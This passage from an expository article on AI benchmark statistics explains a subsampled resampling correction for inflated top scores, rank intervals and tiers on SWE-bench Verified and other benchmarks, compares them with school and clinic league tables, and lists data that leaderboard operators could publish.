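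### Resampling fewer items than the benchmark has

Xu and colleagues keep the resampling method but draw fewer items. For a benchmark with $n$ items they draw $n^{0.9}$, rounded down, which is 268 of the 500 items in SWE-bench Verified. A score based on 268 items is about 1.37 times as noisy as one based on 500. The observed gaps between scores stay the same size, so small gaps that may be due to luck have less influence on the resampled order.

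They use the 5,000 resamples first to correct the scores. Luck inflates the winning score even if nobody tested private variants. If $n^*$ is the number of items in a resample, the correction for position $k$ is

$$\hat{b}_k = \sqrt{\frac{n^*}{n}} \times \text{average of } \big(\bar{y}^*_{(k)} - \bar{y}_{(k)}\big).$$

Here $\bar{y}^*_{(k)}$ is the score of the AI model that takes position $k$ in a resample, and $\bar{y}_{(k)}$ is that AI model's original score. The difference shows how much luck helped it reach that position. The square root scales the result down to the noise level of the full benchmark.

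On SWE-bench Verified, the correction is 1.12 points for first place and less for second. The two leaders were tied, so each score is reduced by the average of the two corrections, 0.90 points, from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on this leaderboard rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

In simulations based on SWE-bench Verified, the winner's score was too high by 1.41 points on average before the correction and by 0.21 points after it. Ordinary resampling with all the items left an error of 0.46 points. Xu and colleagues also split each of 14 real benchmarks in half, chose the winner on one half and scored it again on the other. The correction reduced the average size of the error from 2.38 to 0.73 points. It can overshoot when the leader is far ahead. With two AI models 10 points apart, the true bias was 0.008 points and the average correction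 was 0.18 points.

Xu and colleagues record how often each AI model takes each position and keep the middle 80% as its interval. They form tiers by going down the leaderboard and adding AI models as long as all the intervals in the tier share at least one position. AI models in the same tier may still differ in quality, but the data don't settle their order.

On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders finished first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the resamples, and the third-placed entry did so in 26.4%. The rank intervals are 1–6 for both leaders and 1–7 for the third-placed entry. The entries tied for ninth could rank anywhere from 5th to 21st. The leading tier contains 13 of the 173 entries, and each of the 13 could rank sixth. The next table covers seven of the 14 benchmarks.

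| Benchmark | Items | AI models | Top score | Corrected | In leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2% | 78.3% | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7% | 71.2% | 9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 395 | 14 | 44.3% | 43.4% | 4 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0% | 65.9% | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.3% | 98.1% | 1 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 19 |
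| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 79.8% | 79.7% | 2 |

Across all 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and it exceeded one point on seven of them. Only two benchmarks had a single AI model in the leading tier. The largest corrections were on the two benchmarks with just 50 items. A benchmark needs about four times as many items to halve the expected error in the winner's score. By this rule, SWE-bench Verified would need about 630 items for an error of one point and 2,500 for half a point.

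The rank intervals are less well tested than the score corrections, since both checks above concern scores. The proof that the method finds the right tiers assumes groups of exactly equal AI models and resamples whose share of the benchmark shrinks toward zero as the benchmark grows, but here each resample contains 268 of the 500 items. The method also scales the scores back to the full benchmark but not the ranks, so the ranks show roughly how the order would vary on a benchmark of 268 items. This makes the intervals wider than ordinary resampling would, which helps with near ties, but their exact confidence level is unknown. Xu and colleagues present the intervals as summaries of the resamples and don't claim that they jointly contain all the true ranks.

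The 80% level is also lenient. The leading tier on SWE-bench Verified grows from 13 entries to 24 at 95%, and to 29 at 99%.

### What happens when whole projects vary together

All of this assumes independent items. Xu and colleagues tested the assumption on SWE-bench with two other schemes. One draws items separately within each project, which keeps the mix of projects nearly fixed. The other gives each project $d$ a random multiplier $W_d$, with mean 0 and variance 1, and changes every score to

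$$\bar{y}^*_m = \bar{y}_m + \frac{1}{n}\sum_d W_d \sum_{i \in d}(y_{im} - \bar{y}_m).$$

The multiplier is the same for all items in a project and for all AI models. A project's general difficulty therefore raises or lowers all the models' scores together, and only model-by-source interactions can change their ranking.

| SWE-bench Verified | Independent items | Fixed mix of projects | Whole projects |
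|---|---|---|---|
| Correction for first place | 1.12 points | 1.20 points | 1.16 points |
| Entries in the leading tier | 13 | 12 | 4 |
| Number of tiers | 15 | 15 | 24 |
| First-place share of the third entry | 26.4% | 26.2% | 33.8% |

In the last column, accounting for dependence seems to shrink the leading tier from 13 entries to four, even though it should normally make ranks less certain.

But the tier sizes are not comparable, because the first scheme draws 268 items, whereas the project scheme works at the noise level of all 500. Even if the items were independent, the first scheme would produce noisier scores, wider rank intervals and larger tiers. The formula scales the corrections for first place back to the full benchmark, so they can be compared, and they hardly differ between the two schemes.

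The other SWE-bench variants support this explanation. With whole projects, the leading tier shrank on four of the five variants and stayed the same on the fifth. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 41 projects, the tier shrank from nine entries to seven even though the correction for first place rose from 1.50 to 1.72 points. A larger correction suggests more noise near the top, so the smaller tier is hard to explain except by the difference in scale.

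A fairer test would multiply the project-level changes by 1.37 before ranking, or compare the project scheme with ordinary resampling of all 500 items. Twelve projects would still be too few for a reliable answer. The drop from 13 to four therefore doesn't show that the top ranks on SWE-bench Verified are more certain than they look.

Tau2 Telecom, a set of 114 simulated customer-service cases, gave the opposite result. Its leader finished first in 94.3% of the resamples when the items were treated as independent, but in only 75.5% when three types of problem varied as groups. The correction for first place rose from 0.18 to 1.05 points. The difference in scale can't explain these changes, because the first scheme drew only 70 of the 114 items, and moving to the noise level of all 114 should have made the leader more secure.

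The Telecom result is thus better evidence of dependence than the SWE-bench Verified result, but the 75.5% figure is very rough. Each multiplier can take six values, so three groups allow only 216 different outcomes. Xu and colleagues call these comparisons stress tests. The grouping is also irrelevant for a user whose customers will only ever have these three types of problem in about the same proportions. For that user, the right scheme would be to draw items separately within each type.

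### League tables of schools and clinics

Statisticians knew about wide rank intervals long before AI leaderboards. In the 1990s, governments and newspapers ranked schools and hospitals in league tables. Goldstein and Spiegelhalter (1996) set out the statistical problems in *League Tables and Their Limitations*, including the need to allow for uncertainty in every comparison. Marshall and Spiegelhalter concluded in *Reliability of league tables of in vitro fertilisation clinics* that the ranks of institutions are "extremely unreliable statistical summaries of performance". Small clinics especially could receive undeserved credit or blame.

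Marshall and Spiegelhalter calculated their intervals by resampling, so near ties would have made the intervals too short. The true uncertainty may have been even greater than they reported.

AI leaderboards have one large advantage over these tables. Two AI models can answer the same questions, so the effects of question difficulty that they share cancel when one model's score is subtracted from the other's. Nothing cancels this way between schools, because each teaches its own pupils. An AI leaderboard can therefore separate much closer competitors with the same number of observations, if it uses paired comparisons.

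School league tables and AI leaderboards share a more basic problem, which is that neither directly measures what its users want to know. A parent wants to know how a school will do in future, and a company wants to know how an AI model will do on its own work. Goldstein and Leckie (2008) argued in *School League Tables* that the tables were unfit for choosing a school and should no longer be published. Ending the publication of AI leaderboards would be excessive, because anyone with the item-level results can work out which parts of the order are reliable.

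### What a leaderboard would need to publish

Calculating rank intervals requires no further testing of AI models, only data that the operator of a leaderboard already has or could collect:

- The result of every AI model on every item, including each repeated attempt and any missing results.
- The source documents of each item. If an item uses several, readers also need to know whether it requires all of them.
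- The rule that turns results into a score, with the weight of each benchmark in an overall average.
- The population that the ranking is meant to describe, and how the benchmark's authors chose the documents and items.
- The number of variants that each developer tested before publishing one.

Ancestry is not on this list because it isn't needed for paired comparisons between a fixed set of AI models. Leaderboard operators who invite conclusions about developers or model families should publish ancestry too.

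Many operators keep their items secret so that developers can't train on them, and may not want to release item-level results. They can instead publish the covariance matrix of the scores, which contains each score's variance and each pair's covariance. For 173 entries this is about 15,000 numbers, and it doesn't reveal the content of any item. Any reader could then calculate the standard errors of the differences between scores, apply Holm's correction and count the wins and losses.

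The operator would have to account for shared documents when calculating the matrix, because readers couldn't make that adjustment later. The operator could also usefully publish two matrices, one for new questions about the same documents and one for new documents. An entry could be clearly first for new questions but only known to be somewhere in the top ten for new documents.
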